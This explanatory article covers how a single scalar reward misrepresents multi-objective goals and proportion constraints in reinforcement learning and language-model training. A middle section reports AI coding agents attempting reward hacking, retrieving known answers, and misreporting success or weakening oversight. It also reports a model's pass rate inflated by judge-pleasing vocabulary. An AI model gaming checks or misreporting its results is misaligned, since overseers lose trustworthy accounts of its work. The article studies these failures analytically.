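# Misspecification when one scalar reward stands in for several objectives

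## Rewards, trade-offs and the gap between score and objective

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm makes higher-scoring actions more likely. Researchers have used this method on game-playing programs, robots and wind farms, and AI companies now use it on language models. The score must be a single number, called a scalar reward, because training has to determine which of two behaviours is better, and comparing two lists of numbers often doesn't settle that.

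What people want usually has several attributes. A school wants high test scores and a balanced timetable. Someone who asks a chat assistant about a medicine wants an accurate answer, preferably a short one, but no gain in brevity makes up for a dangerous mistake. Reward misspecification occurs when the scalar reward ranks behaviours differently from the people it serves. A system can then score well while doing the wrong thing, even if its learning algorithm works correctly.

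### Policies and expected return

Murphy (2024) defines the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*. In each state, an agent (the system in training) takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. The rule may be random, for example taking one action with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The return is the sum of the rewards from a whole run. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, a factor of 0.99 reduces a reward of 1 to 0.86 after 15 steps. The expected return, J(π), is the return averaged over the randomness in both the policy and the world. Training searches for a policy with a high J(π).

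The structure of expected return matters for trade-offs. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write it as a sum over every combination of state and action, where each term is the reward for that combination times how often the policy reaches it, with later visits discounted. Apart from the discount, the hundredth visit adds as much as the first.

### A tutoring system with two subjects

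Suppose a tutoring system picks either a maths or a reading exercise for each session. A maths session raises the pupil's test score by 3 points on average, and a reading session by 2. The school wants at least 40% of sessions to be reading. This is a proportion constraint, a requirement on the share of cases in which something happens.

If the system picks maths with probability p, the average gain per session is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p.

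| Maths | Reading | Average gain per session | Within the school's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.0 | No |
| 60% | 40% | 2.6 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | Yes |

A reward that counts only the test score is highest at 100% maths and no reading, which averages 3 points a session. The best split the school permits, 60/40, averages 2.6. Anyone who looks only at the score will conclude that the rule-breaking system is better by 0.4 points a session. The learning algorithm worked correctly, since it maximised the reward the designers supplied.

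### Trading one attribute for another

Engineers who care about several attributes usually combine them into one reward by hand. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes this process for a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The engineers might set a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power, and a negative reward for each time step in which farmers are short of water. The engineers then train the system, watch what it does, and, if they dislike the result, change the numbers and train it again.

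The most common way to combine several objectives into one reward is a weighted sum, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights imply an exchange rate, which is how much of one attribute offsets the loss of one unit of another. For example, if a reward for written answers has a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity, an answer that loses one point of accuracy and gains four of brevity keeps the same total. Because the rate is constant, this is true whether the original answer was excellent or nearly useless.

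Adjusting a weight is also an unreliable way to control the outcome. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for power need not double the power that the plant produces, so engineers have to guess the effect of each change. They add that a single total makes behaviour hard to explain afterwards. If a robot breaks a vase, a scalar value function might show only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451 units. Separate attributes could give an explanation that a person can dispute, such as that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%.

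The alternative is to keep the attributes separate and compare policies on all of them. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of undominated outcomes, where improving any attribute means worsening another. In the tutoring example, with score and reading share as the two attributes, every possible split lies on the front, because raising the maths share by ten percentage points always raises the score by 0.1 points and lowers the reading share by ten percentage points. The front therefore doesn't eliminate any split, and choosing one requires a further criterion.

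The weights in a weighted sum set an exchange rate between objectives, which determines which outcomes score best. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result that every point on the front is optimal under some weighted sum, because the set of attainable outcomes is convex (any mixture of two attainable outcomes is also attainable). However, other points may be optimal under the same weights. In the tutoring system, any fixed bonus for reading that makes a 60/40 split optimal makes every other split optimal too, so no fixed bonus will hold the system at 60/40.

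The constrained problem instead picks a point by maximising one expected reward while keeping others above set thresholds. Its formal version is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). For the tutoring system, let a second reward be 1 for a reading session and 0 for maths, so that its average is the share of reading. Maximising the average score gain while keeping that share at 0.4 or more gives 60% maths and 40% reading. Unlike an exchange rate, the threshold lets no gain in score make up for missing reading below 40%. Above 40%, an extra reading session is worth only its 2 points.

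### Proxy reward, true objective and reward hacking

The true objective is what the designers or users want, with all its attributes and limits. The proxy reward is what training uses in its place. People can seldom write down the true objective, so evaluators approximate it with expert review or separate tests, which have their own errors.

Reward hacking, in plain use, means raising the proxy reward while the true objective falls. Skalse and colleagues mention a well-known case from a racing game, in which a boat spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Their paper gave the idea its first formal definition, and it works by comparing pairs of policies. Let J₁ be the expected return under the proxy reward and J₂ the expected return under the true one. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

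J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then improves the score but worsens the result. In the tutoring example, π is the 60/40 split and π′ is all maths. Strictly, the definition compares two reward functions, and the school's rule is a limit on a share rather than a reward. The comparison still works if we replace J₂ with the school's own ranking, in which any split that keeps the rule ranks above any split that breaks it.

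Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot. A family wants its attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each room at 1. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 2. The proxy and the true reward rank these choices in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms produce such a reversal, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

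That escape depends on the robot making fixed choices. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability one half, while another cleans only the attic. The first has a true value of 1.5 and a proxy score of 0.5, and the second has 1 on both, so the true reward and the proxy again rank the two in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they order every policy identically or one of them is constant.

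So almost every imperfect proxy counts as hackable, which makes the definition a strict test of safety but a weak predictor of hacking. The same paper stresses that a hackable pair of rewards does not guarantee hacking, because training may never find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement clearly too restrictive and argues that a definition should set a threshold on the true reward, below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalizes the resulting definition. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable when the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. This excludes rewards that nobody would sensibly have chosen and policies that merely fall short of the best result.

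Some exploits raise the score without changing performance on the true objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes one in a production system where an AI judge graded the reasons a language model gave for its findings. After a change to the model's instructions introduced vocabulary that the judge scored highly, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not change.

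### Training a language model against a reward

For a language model, the policy is its distribution over responses to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers, and they train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. Finally they use reinforcement learning to raise that score, minus a charge for moving away from the model they started with. Writing r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and π_ref for the starting model or reference policy, training maximises

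average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another; it is zero when they are identical. The charge is the KL penalty and β is its strength. It is there because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and because without it a model may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring replies. The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

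π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy is proportional to the reference policy times the exponential of reward over β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. For a single prompt, the objective for any policy equals β log Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from the formula above. A divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the formula is the unique maximum. A real network can only approximate it.

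Suppose the tutoring system's reference policy splits sessions evenly and the reward is the score gain. With β = 1, the odds of maths against reading are e³ to e², about 2.7 to 1, so maths takes 73% of sessions and reading is already below the school's 40%. With β = 0.25, the odds are about 55 to 1 and maths takes 98%. Lowering β weakens the KL penalty and moves the policy closer to the plain maximum of the reward. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty altogether, on the grounds that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

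### Where the gap comes from

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, a general account that attributes reward hacking to the compression of a rich objective into a simple score, strong optimisation that pushes the policy to where the score is wrong, and the mutual adaptation of policy and evaluator during training. Wahi notes that compression alone does not prove that a reward is misspecified, since for some tasks a single number can order the outcomes perfectly.

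Reward hacking is common in current systems, at least in coding. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects rates from several evaluators. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test suite. An AI auditor used by the coding-tool company Cursor reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a software benchmark and judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer. The research group Transluce classed nearly 2% of real coding sessions as severe cases of misreporting success or weakening oversight. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models reward hack more often. These figures mostly concern coding agents that cheat on a check, and they don't measure how often a reward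 makes a bad trade-off between two attributes.

Bad trade-offs have at least four separate causes, and fixing one may not fix another. In the plain tutoring example, the reward cannot express the limit. The designers know both attributes and their numbers are right, but a rule about the share of sessions has no equivalent in points per session.

Omission and misweighting are more ordinary mistakes, in which a better reward exists but the designers have failed to write it. For example, the school may also care whether pupils still like reading in June, but nobody included that in the reward. Or the figure of 2 points may have come from a test that hardly covers comprehension, when an accurate figure would be 4.

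Problems can also come from how training combines several signals. Suppose the designers add up two reward channels, one for score gains and one for finished exercises. Easy exercises get finished, so the second channel raises the total quickly while the first barely moves. Even if the weights look balanced, what the policy learns also depends on how much each channel varies, how readily it improves, and how the training method uses the rewards. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each response with others to the same prompt.

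With a learned reward model, nobody chooses or writes down an exchange rate between objectives. For example, teachers might compare pairs of weekly plans, and a network might learn to predict their choices. The network's scores then imply a rate between maths and reading, but nobody can read it off directly. If every plan the teachers compared included plenty of reading, the data contain no evidence about plans with none, so the score for an all-maths week is an extrapolation.

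## Why a fixed reward cannot hold a proportion

The designers of the tutoring system could try to protect reading by paying extra for it. Suppose they add a bonus of b points to every reading session, so that a maths session is worth 3 points and a reading session 2 + b. If the system picks maths with probability p, the average reward per session is

3p + (2 + b)(1 − p) = 2 + b + (1 − b)p.

The split affects only the last term. If b is below 1, each extra maths session raises the average, so the best policy is all maths. If b is above 1, each extra maths session lowers it, so the best policy is all reading. At exactly 1, every split averages 3 points. Raising the bonus from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore switches the best policy from all maths to all reading, and no bonus makes 60/40 better than every other split.

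Trial and error doesn't help. If designers saw no reading, they would raise the bonus for it, find that maths had vanished, and lower it again. The training code would be maximising exactly the reward they wrote, though they might suspect it had a bug.

### Why some deterministic policy is always optimal

The same thing happens with any finite number of states and actions, because expected return weights each reward by how often the policy reaches that state and action. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) collects these frequencies in a list, the occupancy measure, and treats choosing a policy as choosing a list. The rewards are constants, so the return is linear in the frequencies. If one policy returns 10 and another returns 20, choosing between them with a fair coin at the start returns 15 on average.

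A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. Any random policy takes each action in each state as often as some mixture of deterministic policies would, so its return is a weighted average of their returns and can't exceed the highest of them. At least one deterministic policy therefore does as well as the best random one, whatever the reward.

A random policy can still be optimal, but only if the deterministic policies it mixes all earn the same reward. The 60/40 split mixes all maths with all reading, so it is optimal only when those two earn the same reward, and then every other split is optimal too.

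Some goals have no deterministic solution, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible, an example Zahavy and colleagues mention. They conclude that for some goals, no fixed reward (one that depends only on the current state and action and never changes over time) has exactly the same best policies as the goal itself. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) give a biological example in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. An animal that must gather food while keeping its risk within a survival budget may do best by foraging half the time, and no scalar reward has that as its only optimum.

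### A two-state example

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a small example in which the best permitted policy has to be random. The system can stay in the left state or move to the right state, where it can only stay. The objective is to maximize one of two rewards while keeping the average of the other from falling below zero.

| State and action | Reward to maximise | Reward to keep at 0 or above |
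|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left, move right | 1 | −1 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 1 |

Szepesvári sets the discount factor to zero, so only the first step counts. Suppose the system starts on the left with probability 0.8, and let q be the probability that it stays there. The two averages are

objective: 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2
constraint: 0.2 − 0.8(1 − q), which must be at least 0.

The constraint allows the system to move right at most a quarter of the time, so the best permitted policy has q = 0.75 and earns 0.4. Of the two deterministic policies, always moving right earns 1 but violates the constraint, because the constrained reward falls to −0.6. Always staying satisfies the constraint but earns only 0.2, so a designer who insists on a deterministic policy gets half the reward of the best permitted policy.

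The best value of q also depends on where the system tends to start, because a constraint on an average ties the system's decisions together. If the system starts on the left with probability 0.9, q rises to about 0.89. If that probability is 0.5 or less, the system can always move right. The left state itself is the same in both cases. A single fixed reward scores decisions one at a time, so one policy is best for every starting distribution.

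Szepesvári points out that a website that randomly decides what each customer sees will face questions about accountability and explanation. Ruling out randomness creates a computational problem, because checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

### Why the right multiplier still fails

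The textbook way to handle a constraint is to attach a price to it, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. For the tutoring system, the combined objective is the average gain plus λ times the amount by which the reading share exceeds 40%:

2 + p + λ((1 − p) − 0.4).

If λ is below 1, the best policy is all maths and the total is 3 − 0.4λ. If λ is above 1, the best policy is all reading and the total is 2 + 0.6λ. The optimal multiplier, λ = 1, minimises this best total. The total is then 2.6, which equals the average gain of the best split the school permits.

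Training with λ fixed at 1 does not guarantee that split, because the total is 2.6 for every value of p. All maths gains 3 points and loses 0.4 for the missing reading, while all reading gains 2 and another 0.6 for the surplus. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that training with the fixed multiplier will produce the split. The multiplier gives the right value for the constrained problem but does not identify the right policy. Setting λ = 1 is the same as setting the bonus b = 1. In the two-state example, λ = 1 likewise makes moving right worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying.

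Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins equally often with any strategy, including always playing rock. But if Alice always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Her even mixture is the only strategy that Bob can't exploit by changing his. In the tutoring system, all maths ties with 60/40 only as long as the multiplier on the reading shortfall stays at 1. If someone raised the multiplier, the total for all maths would fall, but the total for 60/40 wouldn't change, because its shortfall is zero. Training methods that keep adjusting the multiplier use this difference, but those with a fixed weight can't.

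The problem extends beyond choices between two actions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol with a base and two regions. The agent can't stay at the base and must pass through it to get from one region to the other. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at each step solves the task, with a third of the time spent in each place.

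No fixed weights make that policy the only optimal one. Suppose a visit to the base is worth 1 point. If visits to the regions are worth less, the best policy returns to the base every second step, which leaves half the time for the two regions, when together they should get two thirds. If visits to either region are worth more than 1, the best policy is to stay in the more valuable region permanently. If all three are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward.

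### When the cases differ from one another

The argument so far assumes that maths has the same advantage over reading in every session. In real cases the advantage varies, which weakens the argument in one respect. Suppose ten pupils have the same number of sessions each, and maths beats reading by 0.1 points for the first pupil, 0.3 for the second, and so on up to 1.9 for the tenth. A bonus of 0.8 for reading then makes reading the better choice for the first four pupils and maths the better choice for the other six. The overall share of reading is 40%, without ties or randomness. This split also loses the fewest points of any that reaches 40%, because those four pupils lose least by reading.

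Szepesvári cites a theorem that in a finite problem with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. A limit on the overall share is a single constraint, so some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. When there are thousands of different cases, a well-chosen bonus may therefore miss the target only slightly.

But the bonus matches the proportion only for this group of pupils. If better maths exercises add 0.2 points for everyone, the same bonus makes reading best for only three pupils, and the reading share falls to 30%. Even before that change, four pupils get no maths and six get no reading. If the school meant its rule to apply to each pupil, the reward fails for six of the ten.

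### What training does with a tie

Ties are common when language models learn from checkable answers. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so all correct answers get the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that this objective scores a model that always gives one correct solution the same as a model that spreads its answers evenly over all of them. How the trained model distributes its answers depends on the training algorithm.

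They find that small imbalances grow under GRPO. The algorithm draws a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. It reinforces each correct response equally, so a solution that appears more often in the group is reinforced more times and becomes more frequent in the next group. A solution with a probability of 1% has about a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 responses, and training can't reinforce it when it doesn't appear.

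Lochab and colleagues checked this in a small artificial setting with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability exactly. Even when the correct outputs started equally likely, random variation in the samples put an arbitrary one ahead, and training then concentrated probability on it. They ran their analysis and experiments without a KL penalty.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on sampling noise. They study idealised training that follows the exact gradient. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of two outcomes, and a₁ and a₂ for their advantages, meaning reward minus the current average reward. The logarithm of p₁/p₂ then changes at the rate

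p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one gains probability relative to the other. If all outcomes tie exactly, every advantage is zero and the formula gives no drift, so Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is unavoidable is too strong for that case. A tutoring system with only two options and a bonus of exactly 1 would have no systematic drift, although noise in the pupils' scores would still change how often it chose each option. Language models nearly always produce some wrong answers as well, so correct answers have a positive advantage and the drift occurs.

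### The KL penalty as a way out

A KL penalty seems to solve the problem. Because its charge isn't linear in the frequencies, the best policy can be a definite mixture. For any two responses, the formula for the best policy implies

odds under the best policy = odds under the reference × exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose the tutoring system's reference policy splits sessions evenly. The odds of reading against maths are then exp((b − 1)/β). The school wants odds of 40 to 60, or two thirds. With β = 0.1, a bonus b of about 0.96 gives those odds, so here a fixed reward does have the school's split as its single best policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the best policy does too.

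The 40% depends on the balance between several numbers, so it shifts when any of them changes. For example, halving β squares the factor by which the reward changes the odds, so the same bonus then gives odds of about 4 to 9, or 31% reading.

| Bonus b | Reading share at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 27% | 12% | 0.005% |
| 0.96 | 40% | 31% | 1.8% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
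| 1.05 | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |

As β shrinks, the behaviour approaches the all-or-nothing switch of the plain reward. At β = 0.01, the bonus has to lie between about 0.996 and 1 to keep reading between 40% and 50%. The reading share also depends on the average gain from maths and on the reference policy, which, like β and the bonus, are not part of the school's rule. With β = 0.1 and a bonus of 0.96, raising the average gain from maths from 3 to 3.1 points cuts reading from 40% to 20%. Keeping the gain at 3 but starting from a reference policy with 20% reading cuts it to 14%.

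*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) works backwards from a chosen mixture to construct a reward for which KL-regularised training recovers that mixture exactly. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference produces too rarely and negative for outputs that it produces too often. In the tutoring example with β = 0.1, the reward is β times the logarithm of target share over reference share, which gives 0.018 for maths and −0.022 for reading. The bonus of 0.96 leaves the same gap of 0.04 between the two subjects. These rewards do not measure test scores. The designers have built the target mixture into the reward, and they have to recalculate the reward whenever β or the reference changes.

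A sturdier option is to put the proportion into the reference policy. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that when two responses earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the reference's ratio between them at any β. A tutoring system that starts at 60/40 and has a bonus of exactly 1 should therefore stay at 60/40. But the rewards must be equal to within a small fraction of β. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 points in the gap between the rewards moves reading from 40% to either 20% or 64%, depending on the error's sign.

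### Lost proportions in language models

Small reward gaps matter a great deal at the values of β developers often use. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the typical range at 0.01 to 0.1 and consider a reward model trained on comparisons by people who disagree. The standard method fits scores so that the gap between two responses' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one to the other. The KL formula divides this gap by β, which raises the odds to the power 1/β. If 80% of people prefer one response and 20% the other, the odds are 4 to 1. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, the odds become 4¹⁰ to 1, and the trained model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

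The same calculation applies to the tutoring system. If teachers chose the reading session in 40% of comparisons, training at β = 1 would reproduce that share, and training at β = 0.1 would reduce it to 1.7%.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the policy varied and one that keeps it close to the reference, each with its own strength. At one setting, the model reproduces the population's proportions, weighted by the reference. Their models worked best between that setting and the standard one. They suggest this may be because some of the disagreement in preference data is noise, in which case favouring the majority removes mistakes. The loss of proportion matters when people want to see the minority answer.

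These results describe the optimum, and actual training can drift further. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with a 4-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it to write maths solutions about equally often in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French, and programs about equally often in five programming languages. Then they trained it with GRPO, rewarding only correctness and applying a KL penalty of strength 0.04 for moving away from that balanced starting point. The model concentrated on Chinese on one maths benchmark and on Spanish on the other. On programming it largely went back to Python.

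The KL formula doesn't obviously predict such a large shift. With a right-or-wrong reward, the probabilities of all correct answers are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative proportions should stay as they were in the reference model. If the starting model is right 80% of the time in one language and 70% in another, the best policy on such a prompt should favour the first by about 8 to 7. Large differences in accuracy could explain a return to Python, one of the model's strongest programming languages. For the maths results, the feedback that Lochab and colleagues describe seems a likelier cause, but the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between the two causes.

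Models can lose variety in training stages other than reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning and averaged the results over 15 tasks. The "Think" and "Instruct" models learn first from examples (supervised fine-tuning), then from preference pairs, and finally by reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" models skip the first two stages.

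| Olmo 3 models | Change from example training | Change from preference pairs | Change from reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. The Think models lost most of their diversity while imitating examples from only two teacher models. These runs used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage, so they don't test the formula above. The averages also hide exceptions such as grade-school maths problems, where reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct model. Diversity also isn't the same as proportion, because a model can give varied answers in the wrong proportions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that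 some models instead produce outputs more varied than the target.

### Proportions inside one output and across many

This applies when the reward scores each choice separately. If the reward depends on the whole set of choices, a proportion is easy to enforce. Suppose the tutoring system writes a weekly plan of ten sessions as a single output, and the designers score the plan by its total gain, minus 100 points if it contains fewer than four reading sessions. The best plan has six maths and four reading sessions and gains 26 points. An all-maths plan would gain 30 points but lose 100. The best policy can be deterministic, because a single plan contains the mixture. The same applies to a language model asked for an essay with at least 40% of its paragraphs on one subject, because a grader can read the whole essay and count the paragraphs.

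A system that acts step by step can get the same benefit from a running tally. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state, and reduces the reward when the total exceeds the limit. The tutoring system would then choose each session based on how many reading sessions the week already contains. This is consistent with the earlier results, because they assume that the states and actions stay the same, and adding the tally enlarges the state.

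The size of the penalty is a separate choice. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares its own bounded penalty with an earlier method that makes the reward minus infinity once the system violates the constraint. An infinite penalty is meant to keep practically every run within the limit, which is stricter than the school's rule if the school only cares about the average over a year.

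Neither method helps when the reward scores each output alone. A grader who reads one tutoring session can't tell whether it belongs to the 60% or the 40%. A chat assistant likewise answers each user without access to its answers to other users, and each answer may look fine by itself.

OpenAI ran into this problem with a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company found that in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for this personality tended to score responses with the words "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them. One goblin in one answer does no harm, and a grader might reasonably enjoy it. But the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The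 habit also spread to other parts of the models. According to OpenAI's *where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality, removed the reward signal, and filtered training data that contained creature words.

Asking for the right proportion in the prompt is unreliable too. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the failure to the individual call. A model may describe a distribution correctly but fail to draw from it, and the error remains when many calls are combined. The paper cites earlier work on opinion questions in which asking a model to write out the probabilities worked better than counting its separate answers. With that approach, the model states the proportions in a single output, and ordinary software can then draw the samples.

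Training can control a share across separate outputs only if the reward depends on how often the policy currently produces each kind. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current frequency. Under idealised training, the shares then become proportional to the rewards. For the tutoring system, rewards of 3 and 2 would give 60% maths and 40% reading, but only because the two gains happen to be in that ratio. A school that wanted an even split would have to make the rewards equal. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, standard GRPO settled on one region, while the modified version covered all of them and cut the distance from the target distribution by about 90%. In four dimensions the reduction was only about 30%.

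Kulkarni and colleagues let the designer choose the target shares directly. Their method draws several responses to a prompt, sorts them into categories, and compares the observed shares with the target ones. In its simplest form, each response receives a reward equal to the target share of its category minus the observed share. If the target were 60% maths and 40% reading, and a group of ten tutoring sessions contained eight maths and two reading, each reading session would receive 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and each maths session 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. At 60/40 both would receive zero, so the reward stops shifting the proportion once it reaches the target, which no fixed reward can do.

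They add this term to the reward for correct answers. On both maths benchmarks, the trained models came close to an even split between the five languages. But across the maths and programming tests, their share of correct single attempts was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with training on correctness alone. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since a model that must use its weaker languages will make more mistakes.

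The method can also lose a category altogether. In some runs, a category that was supposed to appear regularly fell below 2% of responses. When every response in a group belongs to the same category, they all earn the same proportion reward. GRPO only uses reward differences within the group, so the proportion reward cancels out and does nothing to restore the missing category.

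## Which objectives a single reward can express

A fixed reward can't express a proportion as a goal, and researchers disagree about how many other goals it can't express. In 2004, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. As Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, it holds that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one scalar reward.

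In *Reward is enough*, which Sutton co-wrote, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) claim that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment can produce intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger must learn to recognise nuts and remember where it hid them. This hypothesis is about the abilities that follow from pursuing a goal, whereas Sutton's is about which goals a reward can express. Silver and colleagues also write that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and risk-averse preferences. They prefer a single reward to methods built for several objectives because, they argue, a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

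Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is a special case of the general problem, which allows any number of rewards. They argue that some of the best compromises between objectives are not optimal under any weighting of those objectives, and that no scalar can represent a strict priority of one objective over another. They also argue from biology that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, so one signal couldn't combine them.

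Hamidi and Deacon also criticise the reward hypothesis. They think the difficulty comes from drives that work as limits to satisfy instead of amounts to maximise. They don't think having several drives is enough to refute the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can merge the drives into one number, and if their importance depends on the animal's condition, the state can include that condition.

### A compromise that no weights select

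Suppose the tutoring system chooses one of three plans for each pupil's term. Plan A raises the maths score by 10 points and leaves the reading score unchanged, plan B does the reverse, and plan C raises both scores by 4 points. No other plan is at least as good as C in both subjects, so C is on the Pareto front.

If maths has a weight of w and reading has a weight of 1 − w, plan A scores 10w, plan B scores 10(1 − w), and plan C always scores 4. Since w and 1 − w can't both be below one half, at least one of A and B scores 5 or more, so no weighted sum selects C.

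Defenders of weighted sums can reply that C isn't such a good compromise. If the system tosses a coin for each pupil to assign A or B, the average gain is 5 points in each subject, which beats C in both. Once the system can choose at random, C is no longer on the front of average outcomes, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that every point on that front is optimal under some weights.

This reply works if the school cares only about its averages, but not if every pupil has to learn both subjects, because the coin toss leaves each pupil with no progress in one of them. The table shows the difference, with success measured as the smaller of the two gains.

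| Choice | Average gain in maths | Average gain in reading | Smaller of the two averages | Average of each pupil's smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The fourth column applies the measure of success, or utility, to the average outcome, which gives the scalarised expected return (SER). The last column applies the utility to each outcome before averaging, which gives the expected scalarised return (ESR). The two always agree when the utility is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For other utilities, they can conflict. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy that averages 1.5 times as much as its rival on both objectives but has a utility of zero in every run.

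*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives medical treatment as an example of where ESR fits. A patient weighing a cure against its side effects cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, which applies the utility to the rewards at each time step. This suits combinations that are dangerous whenever they occur, but it can't enforce a balance over time. Each tutoring session covers only one subject, so the smaller of the two gains is zero in every session and every policy scores the same.

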